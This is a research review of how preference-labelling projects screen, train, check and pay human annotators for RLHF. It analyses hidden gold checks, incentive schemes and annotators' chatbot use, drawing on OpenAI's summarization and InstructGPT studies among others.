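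The researchers kept checking random samples and noticed almost no problems after the first week. This is good evidence that the selected annotators ended up doing careful work, but it doesn't show what the feedback contributed or whether feedback would have helped the candidates who failed the qualifying test.

### Experiments on training

Studies that compare different kinds of training come closer to measuring learning. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared five ways of preparing people for difficult web-search puzzles. Showing them an expert's solutions beat the other methods on nearly every measure. The researchers then found that solutions by other annotators, filtered by length, led to even larger learning gains, so this kind of training need not take much expert time. People do better on these puzzles with good search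 strategies, which they can pick up from an example.

Training did much less for people trying to recognise machine-written text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators judged whether a person or a language model had written various stories, news articles and recipes. Without training, they couldn't tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. The researchers tried training them with detailed instructions, annotated examples, and paired examples of human and machine text, but none of these significantly improved accuracy across all three kinds of text.

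The examples made people suspect a machine more often and pay more attention to the content. This should worry anyone who trains preference annotators, because training can change people's answers without making them more accurate.

Help during a task can also improve people's work without teaching them much. In the experiments in *Working in Pairs* (2018), people did significantly better work when they could communicate with a partner, but this had little effect on how well they later did the same kind of task alone. A project that gives a lot of help at the lower levels should therefore test annotators without help before promoting them.

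A project that moves annotators to harder tasks shouldn't rely only on their own reports of how much they have learned. In *Exploring the Effects of Goal Setting When Training for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2021), Rechkemmer and Yin randomly assigned people different goals during training. The goals changed how much people thought they had learned, but not how much they actually learned or how well they worked afterwards.

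How the project gives feedback may also matter. According to the survey by Hettiachchi and colleagues, feedback varies in how soon it arrives, how detailed it is and who provides it. Both expert and peer feedback can improve the work, but either is hard to deliver promptly on a large project. Gravity Spy's messages arrive at once because experts classified the pictures beforehand, but the messages give only the correct type, without a reason. Preference annotators probably need the reason too, since someone who reads only "the experts chose A" doesn't learn which flaw she overlooked in B.

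### From easy preference pairs to hard ones

Some preference projects, including OpenAI's, have trained annotators with feedback, but a limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no test of annotator levels on preference data. The nearest result comes from training reward models. *mR3* (2025) compared several orders of training examples and got the best results by going from easy to hard, with difficulty measured by how often another language model answered correctly, and then by length. This doesn't show that people would learn better in the same order, or that annotators who do well on easy pairs are the right ones for hard pairs.

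Evidence from other tasks suggests that performance on easy items is a poor predictor of skill on hard ones. In the Microsoft data, the six groups of annotators just below the best all had error rates within one percentage point of the best group's on the easiest items. On the hardest items, their error rates were 19 to 35 points higher than the best group's. If the best group is wrong on 1% of the easiest items and 20% of the hardest, distinguishing one of its members from a member of the middle group, with a 5% risk of error each way, would take about 1,500 of the easiest items but only 26 of the hardest. Gravity Spy volunteers who got through three levels were likewise right only 56% of the time at the fourth.

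Easy items can still help by removing careless annotators. A group with equal numbers of the careless, careful and expert annotators from the earlier example would average 77.5% on hard pairs. Promoting only those with near-perfect records on easy pairs raises the average to 85%, but adding more easy items can't raise it further. The test for promotion should therefore use items from the level the annotator wants to enter.

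The project also has to sort its pairs by difficulty, and a reward model may predict poorly which ones people find hard. When Crowston and colleagues compared the computer model's confidence with volunteers' accuracy, volunteers were right between 88% and 96% of the time at every level of confidence. Volunteers were also generally accurate on 4,071 glitches that experts had classified, whatever the model's confidence. Preference pairs are different enough that a reward model might do better, but a project should check this on pairs with known answers before using the model's scores to set levels.

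Another option is to sort items by how often annotators agree on them. *Learn like a Pathologist* (2020), a study of computer models that classify medical images, treats an image as easy if annotators agree about it and hard if they don't. That makes sense when each image has a correct diagnosis. With preference pairs, it would put the two road-trip summaries, which divided readers 11 to 11, in the hardest level along with the subtlest errors in mathematics. An expert can find a mathematical error that others miss, but is no better placed to decide whether a summary should mention the route. A project that wants to know what people prefer should show such pairs to more people, rather than reserve them for more skilled annotators.

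Crowston and colleagues warn that feedback from a model could also teach volunteers the model's peculiarities. In their data, when a volunteer and the model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong type 75% of the time, even though the known-answer feedback came from experts. If a reward model supplied the accepted answers for a system of levels, annotators would advance by learning to agree with it, and those who agreed with it most would judge the hardest pairs.

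## Hidden checks during the work, and what they reward

A month after passing an entry test, an annotator may be tired or in a hurry, or may have picked up a habit such as favouring the longer response. Hidden checks can catch these changes.

Pooled results can also show problems that no single annotator's record would show. Suppose 100 annotators each see ten hidden checks an hour, and get 95% of them right in the first hour of a shift and 91% in the fourth. For one annotator, the difference is less than half an answer. Over 1,000 checks in each hour, the difference is about 3.5 times its standard error, so if the checks were equally hard, the project has good reason to shorten its shifts.

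Staff can detect drift in an annotator's judgment by looking at which checks she misses. If a growing share of her mistakes are on pairs where the shorter response is better, they can talk to her about length before the habit affects thousands of labels.

### How often to check

A project that makes 10% of its items hidden checks pays for ten answers to get nine real labels, so each label costs 11% more. At 20%, it pays for five answers to get four labels, and each label costs 25% more. If an answer costs a dollar, 10,000 real labels cost about $11,100 with 10% checks and $12,500 with 20%.

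Using more checks costs more but detects careless work sooner. Suppose a careful annotator gets 99% of the checks right, then starts reading only half the pairs and guessing on the rest. Her accuracy on the checks drops to 74.5%. If the project flags anyone who misses two of any ten consecutive checks, it will flag her after about eight checks on average. By then she will have given about 72 real labels if 10% of the items are checks, or about 32 if 20% are.

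At the higher rate, the project gets 100 fewer real labels per 1,000 answers but avoids about 40 doubtful ones each time she lapses. She would have to lapse two or three times in those 1,000 answers for the higher rate to be worthwhile, unless a bad label does much more harm than a missing one.

Projects can use fewer checks by testing newcomers often and established annotators rarely. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi and colleagues placed checks at Fibonacci positions (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on) for the first 50 tasks, then made one task in 20 a check. Someone who completed 100 tasks got 11 checks, compared with 20 at a constant rate of one in five. A project that copies this schedule should vary the positions at random, since annotators could learn a fixed sequence.

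### Refreshing the pool

Annotators can learn to recognise a small, reused pool of check items, so a project has to keep adding new ones. If an annotator gives 1,000 answers a week, 10% of them to checks, and sees each check item only once, a pool of 100 items, the most that Liu and colleagues recommend, lasts only a week.

A bigger pool also makes it less useful for annotators to compare notes. If two people each get 100 checks drawn at random from a pool of 500, they share about 20, whereas with a pool of 100 they share all of them. But if each ordinary pair goes to only one person, any item that both have seen must be a check. The project can avoid this by giving some ordinary pairs to several annotators, which also lets it measure agreement.

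New checks can come from ordinary pairs on which several annotators and an expert independently agreed. The project should try out these checks before it counts annotators' answers to them.

Comparing accuracy on old and new items can reveal leaks. If annotators get 97% right on items used for weeks but only 88% on equally difficult new ones, some annotators probably recognise the old items, which the project should retire.

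According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, the CrowdFlower researchers got the best results when the accepted answers to their training items were spread evenly over the possible labels. With preference pairs, the better response should come first about half the time and be the longer one about half the time, so that annotators can't score well by always picking the first response or the longer one.

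### Combining old and new scores

An overall average can hide a recent decline. Suppose an annotator gets 95 of her first 100 checks right and then only five of the next ten. Her overall score is still 91%. A weighted average reacts faster:

new score = w × latest result + (1 − w) × old score

The latest result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a miss, and w sets how quickly old results lose weight. Over those ten checks, her score falls from 95% to about 66% if w is 0.1, and to about 77% if w is 0.05.

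The faster score also moves more by chance. With w at 0.1, it varies about as much as a plain average of 19 checks, and with w at 0.05, as much as an average of 39. A project can keep both a long-run average and a recent score for each person, and use the first to decide which tasks she gets and the second to decide whether she needs a closer look. It should compare her results only with other people's on the same items, because a run of hard checks can look like a decline.

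### After a missed check

One miss on a clear item is a reason for more testing. Suppose 5% of annotators read only half the pairs and the rest read them all. With the accuracies in the earlier example, an annotator who has just missed a check has a 57% chance of being a half-reader. If she misses the next check too, the chance rises to 97%. If she gets it right, the chance falls only to 50%, because half-readers also get most checks right. She needs 12 correct answers in a row after the first miss to bring the chance back below 5%.

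Two misses in ten aren't enough for automatic removal either. Over 100 checks, that rule will flag about 8% of the annotators who read every pair carefully, or 16 of every 200. A fairer procedure is to explain the missed items, retest the annotator on new ones and remove her only if she fails again. Before blocking people, the CrowdFlower researchers similarly warned them that their accuracy was too low and told them to reread the instructions. Explaining an item reveals that it was a check, so the project shouldn't give it to that annotator again.

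The project must also decide what to do with the labels the annotator gave before it noticed her lapse. Appen's rule of discarding all of them wastes good work if she lapsed only recently. In the example with 10% checks, discarding her last 150 answers would cover the whole lapse about nine times in ten. Having someone else relabel a sample of her earlier pairs would show whether to discard more.

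### Checks that annotators can see

After annotators answer a check item, a project can also tell them it was a check and show them how they did. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this visible gold. They tested it on Amazon Mechanical Turk by asking annotators to draw boxes around all the faces in a photograph. The task used 140 photographs, each with one to 14 faces. The annotators came from a group that had already qualified for this kind of work.

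The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero and a perfect box scored 100. After each visible check, annotators saw their score, the faces they had missed and the correct boxes.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No visible checks | 73.7 |
| Pay matched to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low basic pay plus a bonus for correct boxes | 59.5 |
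| Photographs split into smaller tasks | 71.7 or 67.5 |
| Several people add to the same photograph in turn | 55.6 |
| Visible checks at the start only | 75.5 |
| Visible checks, one task in five | 75.5 |
| Visible checks, frequent at first and then rarer | 75.7 |
| Visible checks, one task in five, with a bonus | 74.7 |
| Visible checks with extra tests, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

In the first round of experiments, visible checks were the only method that beat ordinary work without checks, and the gain was about two points. The paper reports it as statistically significant, but the test compared individual answers, and one person could supply many. Only 24 people took part in the condition without checks, so chance differences between the groups may matter more than the test suggests.

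The timing of the checks made little difference to average quality. However, when people had no checks or had them only at the start, quality declined as they completed more tasks, while it stayed steady when checks continued throughout. This supports checking people during the work, though selection may explain some of the difference. Annotators could leave whenever they liked, and many who were given visible checks left after a few tasks, so those who stayed may have been more careful.

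The final version added a banner showing annotators their running score, a bonus for those above certain thresholds, and another check immediately after each failure. It also blocked people who failed three checks in a row if their average was too low. The score of 79.3 is 5.6 points above ordinary work (the paper's 7.5% is the relative gain). The researchers credit the new interface with making people more careful on crowded photographs. But blocking poor annotators would raise the average even if nobody improved, and no version of the experiment tested blocking alone.

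The rule for extra checks would also work less well on preference pairs. People can't draw accurate boxes around faces by luck, so one pass is good evidence of effort. On a preference pair, someone who guesses passes half the time, so after one failure she has a 75% chance of passing at least one of the next two checks and going back to ordinary work.

### Just enough effort to pass

Even if annotators can't recognise the checks, they may know the pass mark. Suppose a project pays a monthly bonus to annotators who get at least 90% of their hidden checks right, and that someone who reads a pair gives the accepted answer 99% of the time. An annotator can then earn the bonus without reading every pair.

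| Share of pairs she reads | Chance of the bonus with 50 checks | Chance of the bonus with 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 90% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 86% | 80% | 96% |
| 80% | 54% | 31% |

With 50 checks, she has to read about 90% of the pairs to be reasonably safe. With 500, she can read only 86% and be safer, because luck affects her score less. More checks catch the person who reads 80%, but they also let a calculating annotator work closer to the limit.

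The company could set the pass mark so that the annotator's best choice is exactly the effort it wants. But she will then be working close to the pass mark, and will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the company has to offer more money on average to make the job worth taking. If it could observe her effort directly, it could pay her for that effort and save the extra money.

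In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how quickly this loss shrinks as the number of checks, n, increases. For a pass-or-fail bonus, it shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(n × log n)

For pay that rises in proportion to the measured score, it shrinks in proportion to

1 / n

They also prove that no other way of paying can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. The table shows how much of the loss remains at 100 checks under each formula.

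| Checks | Pass-or-fail bonus | Pay proportional to score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 66% | 50% |
| 400 | 44% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 10% |

A company that pays in proportion to the score needs 1,000 checks to reduce the loss to a tenth of its value at 100 checks, while one that pays a bonus needs about 5,400. The formulas describe only how fast each loss shrinks once the number of checks is large, so they don't show which loss is greater at 100 checks.

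The bonus does worse because the annotator adjusts her effort. As the project adds checks, her score becomes more accurate and she can save effort at little risk, so she moves closer to the pass mark and keeps some chance of missing the bonus. If her effort stayed fixed above the mark, that chance would shrink exponentially with the number of checks. With proportional pay, a slightly better score always earns slightly more, so further effort always raises her expected pay. Each check affects only a small part of that pay, and luck largely cancels out across checks.

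The results rest on several assumptions:

- The annotator can choose any level of effort, and puts the same effort into checks and ordinary items.
- She knows how the company calculates her pay and does what suits her best.
- She prefers steady pay to risky pay with the same average.
- Extra effort never becomes easier as she does more of it.
- Better labels benefit the company, but each further improvement is worth no more than the one before.
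- Pay has an upper and a lower limit, and the ideal effort lies somewhere between none and full.
- The results of different checks are independent.
- The company knows enough about her preferences to predict how she will respond.

If the annotator doesn't mind risk, the right proportional contract eliminates the loss, however few checks there are. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues showed that if she can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, such as careful and careless, the loss from a pass-or-fail bonus shrinks exponentially as the number of checks grows. The advantage of proportional pay therefore depends on annotators being able to cut their effort by small amounts, which seems realistic for someone reading hundreds of pairs.

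*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, the other paper on pay by Liu and colleagues, extends the result on the rate for bonuses from right-or-wrong checks to a broad class of scoring methods, including ratings of how well annotators write responses. The proof uses the fact that the average of many measurements approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the individual measurements look like.

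Clearer checks reduce the loss under either system. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures the information in one check as

c² / (1 − c² × θ²)

where θ is again the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully. For a known-answer item, c is 2p − 1, where p is the chance that a careful annotator gives the accepted answer. With θ at 0.9, an item on which p is 0.99 provides about 4.3 units of information, and one on which p is 0.75 provides about 0.31. A company that pays in proportion to the score would need about 14 of the disputed items to replace one clear item.

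Neither paper compares the two kinds of pay on real annotators. The numerical comparisons are simulations with assumed preferences and costs, and the Prolific experiment offered everyone a pass-or-fail bonus. The face-labelling study gives some reason to be cautious about proportional pay, because a similar scheme that paid people mainly for correct boxes produced one of the lowest scores, 59.5. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that the low guaranteed pay put people off doing extra work for a bonus they might not get. They also found no significant difference between offering a bonus and warning people that poor results would exclude them from future tasks. A project that tries proportional pay should probably keep a decent guaranteed wage and make only part of the pay depend on the checks.

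### Annotators who use a language model

Hidden checks also depend on the annotator answering them herself. She could instead give each pair to a chatbot and click the response it recommends.

The most recent measurements come from surveys with written answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, copying and pasting, and estimated that the share who used a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm who had used one. All participants had approval rates above 98% on their platform, so a good reputation did little to screen out model use.

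Earlier estimates that Xu and Malkin cite mostly fall between these extremes. One group estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model on a summarising task, and in another survey 34% of participants said they had used one. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) questioned researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing had noticed workers using language models. The share of workers who used them may be much higher or lower than 44%.

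These figures don't carry over directly to preference labelling. Choosing a response takes only a click, so annotators may feel less need for a chatbot's help than when they have to write. But reading two long responses takes time, and a click leaves no chatbot prose for anyone to recognise.

Known-answer items are poor protection against annotators who use chatbots, because the project chose items with clear answers, which a language model is likely to get right. Xu and Malkin note that models can pass ordinary attention and comprehension checks, arguably better than people can. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 outperformed both experts and crowd workers at labelling political tweets. The problem is probably worse if a reward model selected the checks, since at least one model is then confident about every pair.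 An annotator who relies on a chatbot may therefore score higher than a careful person and earn promotion or extra pay.

The damage would be on pairs where people disagree. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer response A and 30% prefer B, but 40 of 100 annotators use the same chatbot, which always chooses A. The recorded split becomes 82 to 18, and the score gap that a reward model learns from this pair rises from 0.85 to 1.52. If the chatbot always chooses B, the split becomes 42 to 58, and the reward model learns to prefer the less popular response. All 40 could still score perfectly on the hidden checks, and because they would agree with one another, methods that estimate skill from agreement would rate them as reliable.

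Velutharambath and colleagues point out that using a model may matter less for factual tasks than for studies of human judgement. If choosing between two answers depends on whether a computer program works, a chatbot could help an annotator choose correctly. But if the project is paying to learn which of two sound answers people prefer, an annotator who relies on a chatbot gives it the chatbot's preference instead.

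The available defences against AI use are incomplete. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but they didn't try this on Mechanical Turk, where the problem was far larger. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the use of language models but also lowered the quality of the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding questions designed to expose AI use. Keystrokes reveal less when annotators only click to choose a response, but a project can still record whether they copy the responses or leave the page before choosing.

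Very fast answers are another warning sign. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed language models in their data, 28 mentioned unusually quick completion. Velutharambath and colleagues regard this as a good sign of low effort, whatever the cause. A project could also include checks that people get right and current chatbots get wrong, but it would have to replace them as chatbots improve. The most direct test is to have an annotator judge a few new pairs on a video call and explain her choices, then compare the results with her usual work.

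AI agents that operate a web browser by themselves could make detection harder. Xu and Malkin found no participants using them, but they collected their data before such agents were generally available. When the researchers tried agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. Stating plainly that only humans may do the work may therefore deter some agents, though a project can't count on every agent to comply.

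## What preference-data projects did and found

The teams behind the best-documented preference datasets made little use of hidden known-answer items. Instead, the researchers judged some pairs of responses themselves, gave the same pairs to annotators and counted how often the annotators agreed with them. A high score therefore shows that an annotator agrees with the researchers about what makes a good response, though other people may not.

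### A project that learned the wrong preference

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used people's choices between summaries to train a language model to summarise text. Their annotators tended to prefer summaries that copied from the original text, and the trained model copied a great deal. The annotators thought its summaries were good, but the researchers thought them fairly poor and often disagreed with the annotators' choices.

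*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this mismatch as the reason for its project's stricter procedure. Several of the same researchers ran that project.

This could have happened even if the annotators were careful. If they all liked copied sentences, neither a self-consistency check nor their agreement with one another would have exposed the problem. The researchers had to compare the annotators' choices with their own to discover it.

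### Training, testing and dismissal

The 2020 project collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. It recruited annotators through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Its quality control had five parts:

1. The researchers judged many pairs themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early annotators and then wrote instructions.
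2. New annotators went through paid training on a common set of pairs. For some pairs, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The project kept people who reached a minimum speed and a minimum agreement rate with the researchers.
3. During the real work, 10% to 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool that other annotators also judged. The researchers used disagreements on these items as a rough measure of quality and showed them to annotators as feedback.
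4. The researchers occasionally labelled more pairs themselves, to measure their agreement with each annotator.
5. The project kept good annotators throughout and dismissed the weakest.

Stiennon and colleagues set a minimum speed, whereas Fürnkranz and colleagues removed people for working too fast, probably because the projects paid differently. Annotators on CrowdFlower earned a fixed sum per judgement, so they could earn more by rushing. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, so slow work cost the project money.

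Nobody fixed the answers for the shared pool in advance, so it wasn't a set of hidden checks. An annotator who disagreed with the others might have been the only one who was right. The training, which used the researchers' choices as the accepted answers, was the closest thing to a known-answer test.

Annotators also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. The researchers found this exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. It probably also made careless work harder, because annotators had to read each summary to describe it.

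The researchers worried that the whole group's standards might gradually shift. To check for this, they included comparisons in most batches between summaries from an earlier model and summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Annotators preferred each kind about as often throughout the project.

This drift check needs no accepted answers, but it detects a change of taste much better than it detects carelessness. Suppose annotators normally prefer the model's summary 43% of the time, a rate Stiennon and colleagues report for one model. If every annotator began guessing on half the pairs, the rate would rise only to 46.5%. Telling those two rates apart takes about 2,200 comparisons, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real change.

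### How often people agreed

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement in several ways, leaving out comparisons on which either the annotator or the researcher had no preference.

| Who agreed with whom | On which comparisons | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with researchers | Pairs of summaries from one model | 77% |
| Researchers with each other | Pairs of summaries from the same model | 73% |
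| Annotators with researchers | All training data (estimate) | 73% |
| Annotators with each other | All training data | 72% |
| Majority of three annotators with researchers | Training pairs with enough labels | 77% |
| Researchers with each other | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

In the first two rows, the rate at which annotators matched the researchers is statistically indistinguishable from the rate at which the researchers matched one another. The first rate is 4 points higher, but the standard errors are 2 points for the first and 4 for the second, so the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

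The similarity between the 73% and the 72% for the training data is more informative. If the annotators had shared a preference that the researchers lacked, such as the 2019 preference for copied text, they would have agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. They didn't, which is decent evidence that the project had fixed the earlier mismatch.

The cause of the improvement is much harder to identify, because Stiennon and colleagues introduced the qualifying test alongside several other changes. Compared with the 2019 project, they worked much more closely with annotators, gave them regular feedback and collected labels in large batches instead of continuously during training. They also used larger models, so the summaries were different. No group of annotators worked under the new instructions without having to pass the test.

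Some of the remaining disagreement came from the pairs themselves. One pair summarized a post by a woman planning her wedding who was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she expects to cry and offend her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. According to the researchers, A is inaccurate, because she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, while B is accurate but misses the post's main point.

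The project told annotators to put essence above accuracy, but also that there were no firm rules for trading one against the other. They were supposed to learn the balance through practice and feedback. When a pair requires that trade-off, an annotator's score depends on whether she has learned to weigh the two as the researchers do.

The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, which suggests that people can settle many disagreements by talking. One person may point out a detail that the other overlooked, or they may agree on how to apply a criterion. But one may also give in to the other, so the figure doesn't show that discussion made their choices more accurate.

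### Leaving out the weaker annotators

Stiennon and colleagues also tried filtering the data before training a reward model, but they report that leaving out people with poorer agreement rates "did not help". This is the most direct evidence in their paper on whether removing annotators helps.

However, everyone in this group had already completed the training and met the minimum agreement rate, so the filter could remove only the weakest of those who had passed. The project also dismissed poor performers, but it trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far, which may have included theirs.

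An invented example shows why the earlier screening matters. Suppose five annotators each supply a fifth of the labels and agree with the researchers on 69%, 71%, 73%, 75% and 77% of pairs. Their average is 73%. Dropping the weakest raises the average to 74% but loses a fifth of the data. If the weakest had been an unscreened person who guessed every time, the average would have started at 69%, and dropping her would have raised it by almost five points.

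The real annotators may have differed about as little as those in the first case. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. But the researchers' agreement with one another also ranged from about 65% to 80% depending on the difficulty of the comparison, so difficulty could account for much of the 20-point range.

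The researchers report the finding in one sentence and don't say how many people they left out, how many labels they lost as a result, or how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The finding is a good reason to doubt that further filtering will help when annotators have already been trained and tested, but it has little bearing on whether a project should admit annotators without a test.

The same project tried filtering labels by confidence. Annotators had marked each choice on a nine-point scale, from strong confidence in one summary to strong confidence in the other. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. The loss of labels that were worse than average but still useful may also explain why removing annotators didn't help.

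The researchers got more reliable labels from the same annotators by taking a majority vote. On pairs that several annotators had judged, the majority choice of three agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. This gain is as large as the one from removing the guesser in the invented example, but it requires three labels per pair instead of one. The researchers usually collected only one so that they could cover more pairs.

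### The InstructGPT screening test

OpenAI's next well-documented screening of annotators was for InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow many kinds of written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers selected about 40 annotators from Upwork and Scale AI. Some prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful content as well as judge quality.

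Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, violent or political material. They ranked several responses to the same prompt by quality. They also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded those responses from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about this to assemble a team with broad knowledge, because the law didn't allow it to hire people by demographic group.

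The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own labels. They set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on each and an average writing score of 6 out of 7, but made the final choice by judgement.

The 75% cut-off for rankings was demanding, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time in the summary project. If the new test had contained 50 comparisons as contentious as those, somebody with a true agreement rate of 73% would have failed about six times in ten. The new test used different prompts and responses, and clearer pairs would have made it easier to pass. But a strict cut-off on contentious pairs would have turned away many people who judged as well as the researchers did, which is a good reason to keep it soft.

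Admitting a poor annotator could also do more harm than before. To save time, InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the project turned each ranking into pairs, from six pairs for four responses to 36 for nine. Ignoring ties, someone who ranked nine responses at random would add about 18 wrong labels with a single ranking.

### When unscreened annotators agree more

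Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. This group produced no training data. The researchers wanted to know whether the finished models would also please people whose preferences hadn't shaped the models.

The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened ones 77.3%, with reported margins of error of 1.5 and 1.3 points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, unless it comes from which people the project happened to hire. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, so the lower figure does not show that the screening test made the team worse.

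But annotators can agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. If every pair has a correct answer and the screened annotators make independent errors, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each is right about 84% of the time. The table shows two ways the unscreened group could have reached 77.3%.

| How the unscreened annotators judge | Agreement with one another | Accuracy |
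|---|---|---|
| Independent errors on all pairs | 77.3% | 87% |
| All choose the same wrong response on a fifth of pairs, with independent errors on the rest | 77.3% | 66% |

In the first case they are slightly better than the screened annotators, and in the second they are far worse. The second case could occur if they shared a preference for long responses and the longer response was the worse one in a fifth of the pairs.

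The two groups may also have faced different work. Where they report the rates, Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether both groups judged the same items. The instructions also changed during the project. Annotators had to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The unscreened group did no training work, so it may have used a rule that was easier to apply consistently.

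The screening could have reduced agreement. It favoured people who matched the researchers' answers and spotted sensitive content, and the researchers deliberately chose a team that knew about different groups and topics. People with different knowledge may notice different problems in a response, so the lower agreement could come from the varied knowledge the project wanted.

The comparison is therefore not evidence for or against screening. To test screening, the researchers could have given both groups the same new pairs, under the same instructions, and compared their choices with answers that several experts had reached independently. Better still, they could have trained a separate reward model on each group's labels. They did neither because they had hired the second group for a different purpose.

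The unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the older model on which it was based, at about the same rate as the screened ones. The model therefore hadn't learned a taste that only the screened team shared. But this is a coarse test, because the improvement was so large. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Two groups could agree about such a big difference and still disagree about many closer pairs.

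### Testing reward models on other annotators

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether a reward model could predict the choices of people whose labels it had not been trained on. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn and using three random starting points each time.

The reward models predicted the choices of annotators left out of their training data 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. The gap of 2.8 percentage points is small, so most of what the models learned also applied to the left-out annotators.

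These rates are close to the 72.6% agreement between screened annotators, so the models seem to predict a person's choice about as well as another person would. They could still have improved. A model that always predicted the majority choice would do better than a randomly chosen annotator, because individual slips would affect it less. At 72.6% agreement, it could be right up to about 84% of the time.

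The experiment is sometimes relevant to a project that wants to replace annotators. If people who pass the same test are largely interchangeable, the project can lose some of them without rebuilding its reward model. The experiment doesn't show that the test caused the similarity, because the researchers divided up the team that had labelled the training data. They would have needed to include the unscreened group to learn whether a model trained on either group's labels predicts the other group's labels equally well.

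### Trained staff and outside annotators

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at the Chinese company Baichuan AI, compared two groups of annotators in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. The first group were highly educated in-house staff who had been through several rounds of specialised training, and the second were hired from the general public.

Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses to questions about general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and other subjects. They could mark either response as better or the two as equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%.

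That leaves about a quarter of the pairs, roughly 53, on which one group saw a difference and the other didn't. The groups gave opposite verdicts on only about nine pairs. When Yan and colleagues left out verdicts of "equal", agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. These figures don't add up to 100%, so the calculation must have removed only one group's "equal" verdicts. When both groups expressed a preference, they therefore agreed about 92% of the time.

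Trained and untrained people seldom preferred different responses. They differed mainly over whether either response in a pair was better. This makes the difference between the groups look modest for a project that forces annotators to choose, because a forced choice on such pairs may depend on small details or on chance.

The comparison has no accepted answers, so it can't show which group was right when they disagreed. Yan and colleagues also don't report how often two trained annotators agreed with each other. If that rate was also about 70%, the gap between the groups would reflect the ordinary difficulty of the task, not training. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, in a calculation that didn't include the option of calling a pair equal.

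The researchers then asked GPT-4 to judge 85 pairs, favouring those on which the two groups had disagreed. It agreed with the trained annotators on 64% and with the outside ones on 44%. This somewhat supports the trained group's judgments, but only if GPT-4 judges these pairs well. The higher agreement may instead reflect a shared bias, such as towards a particular style of explanation.

In the main text, Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the 70% and conclude that AI annotators are less consistent with experts than people are. The figures don't support that conclusion because they come from different selections of pairs, and a judge tested mostly on disputed pairs is likely to score lower.

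### Better instructions as a rival explanation

When agreement rises after a project introduces a gate, clearer instructions may be part of the reason. *Multimodal RewardBench* shows how large their effect can be.

Unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75% after Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as an error of vision, reasoning or knowledge. The revised instructions gave annotators a reason to reject a photograph's description that read only "this is a photo of a person", even though it contained no false statement.

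Three annotators judged each response. When they weren't unanimous, two still agreed, so one of the three pairs matched. Two randomly chosen annotators therefore agreed 74% of the time before the revision (the 61% of cases that were unanimous, plus a third of the other 39%) and 83% afterwards. On comparisons between two responses, the share without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

A nine-point rise in agreement between two people is about twice the gap between InstructGPT's screened and unscreened annotators, and more than Stiennon and colleagues gained by asking three people instead of one. If Yasunaga and colleagues had introduced a stricter entry test in the same week, they might easily have credited the test with the rise.

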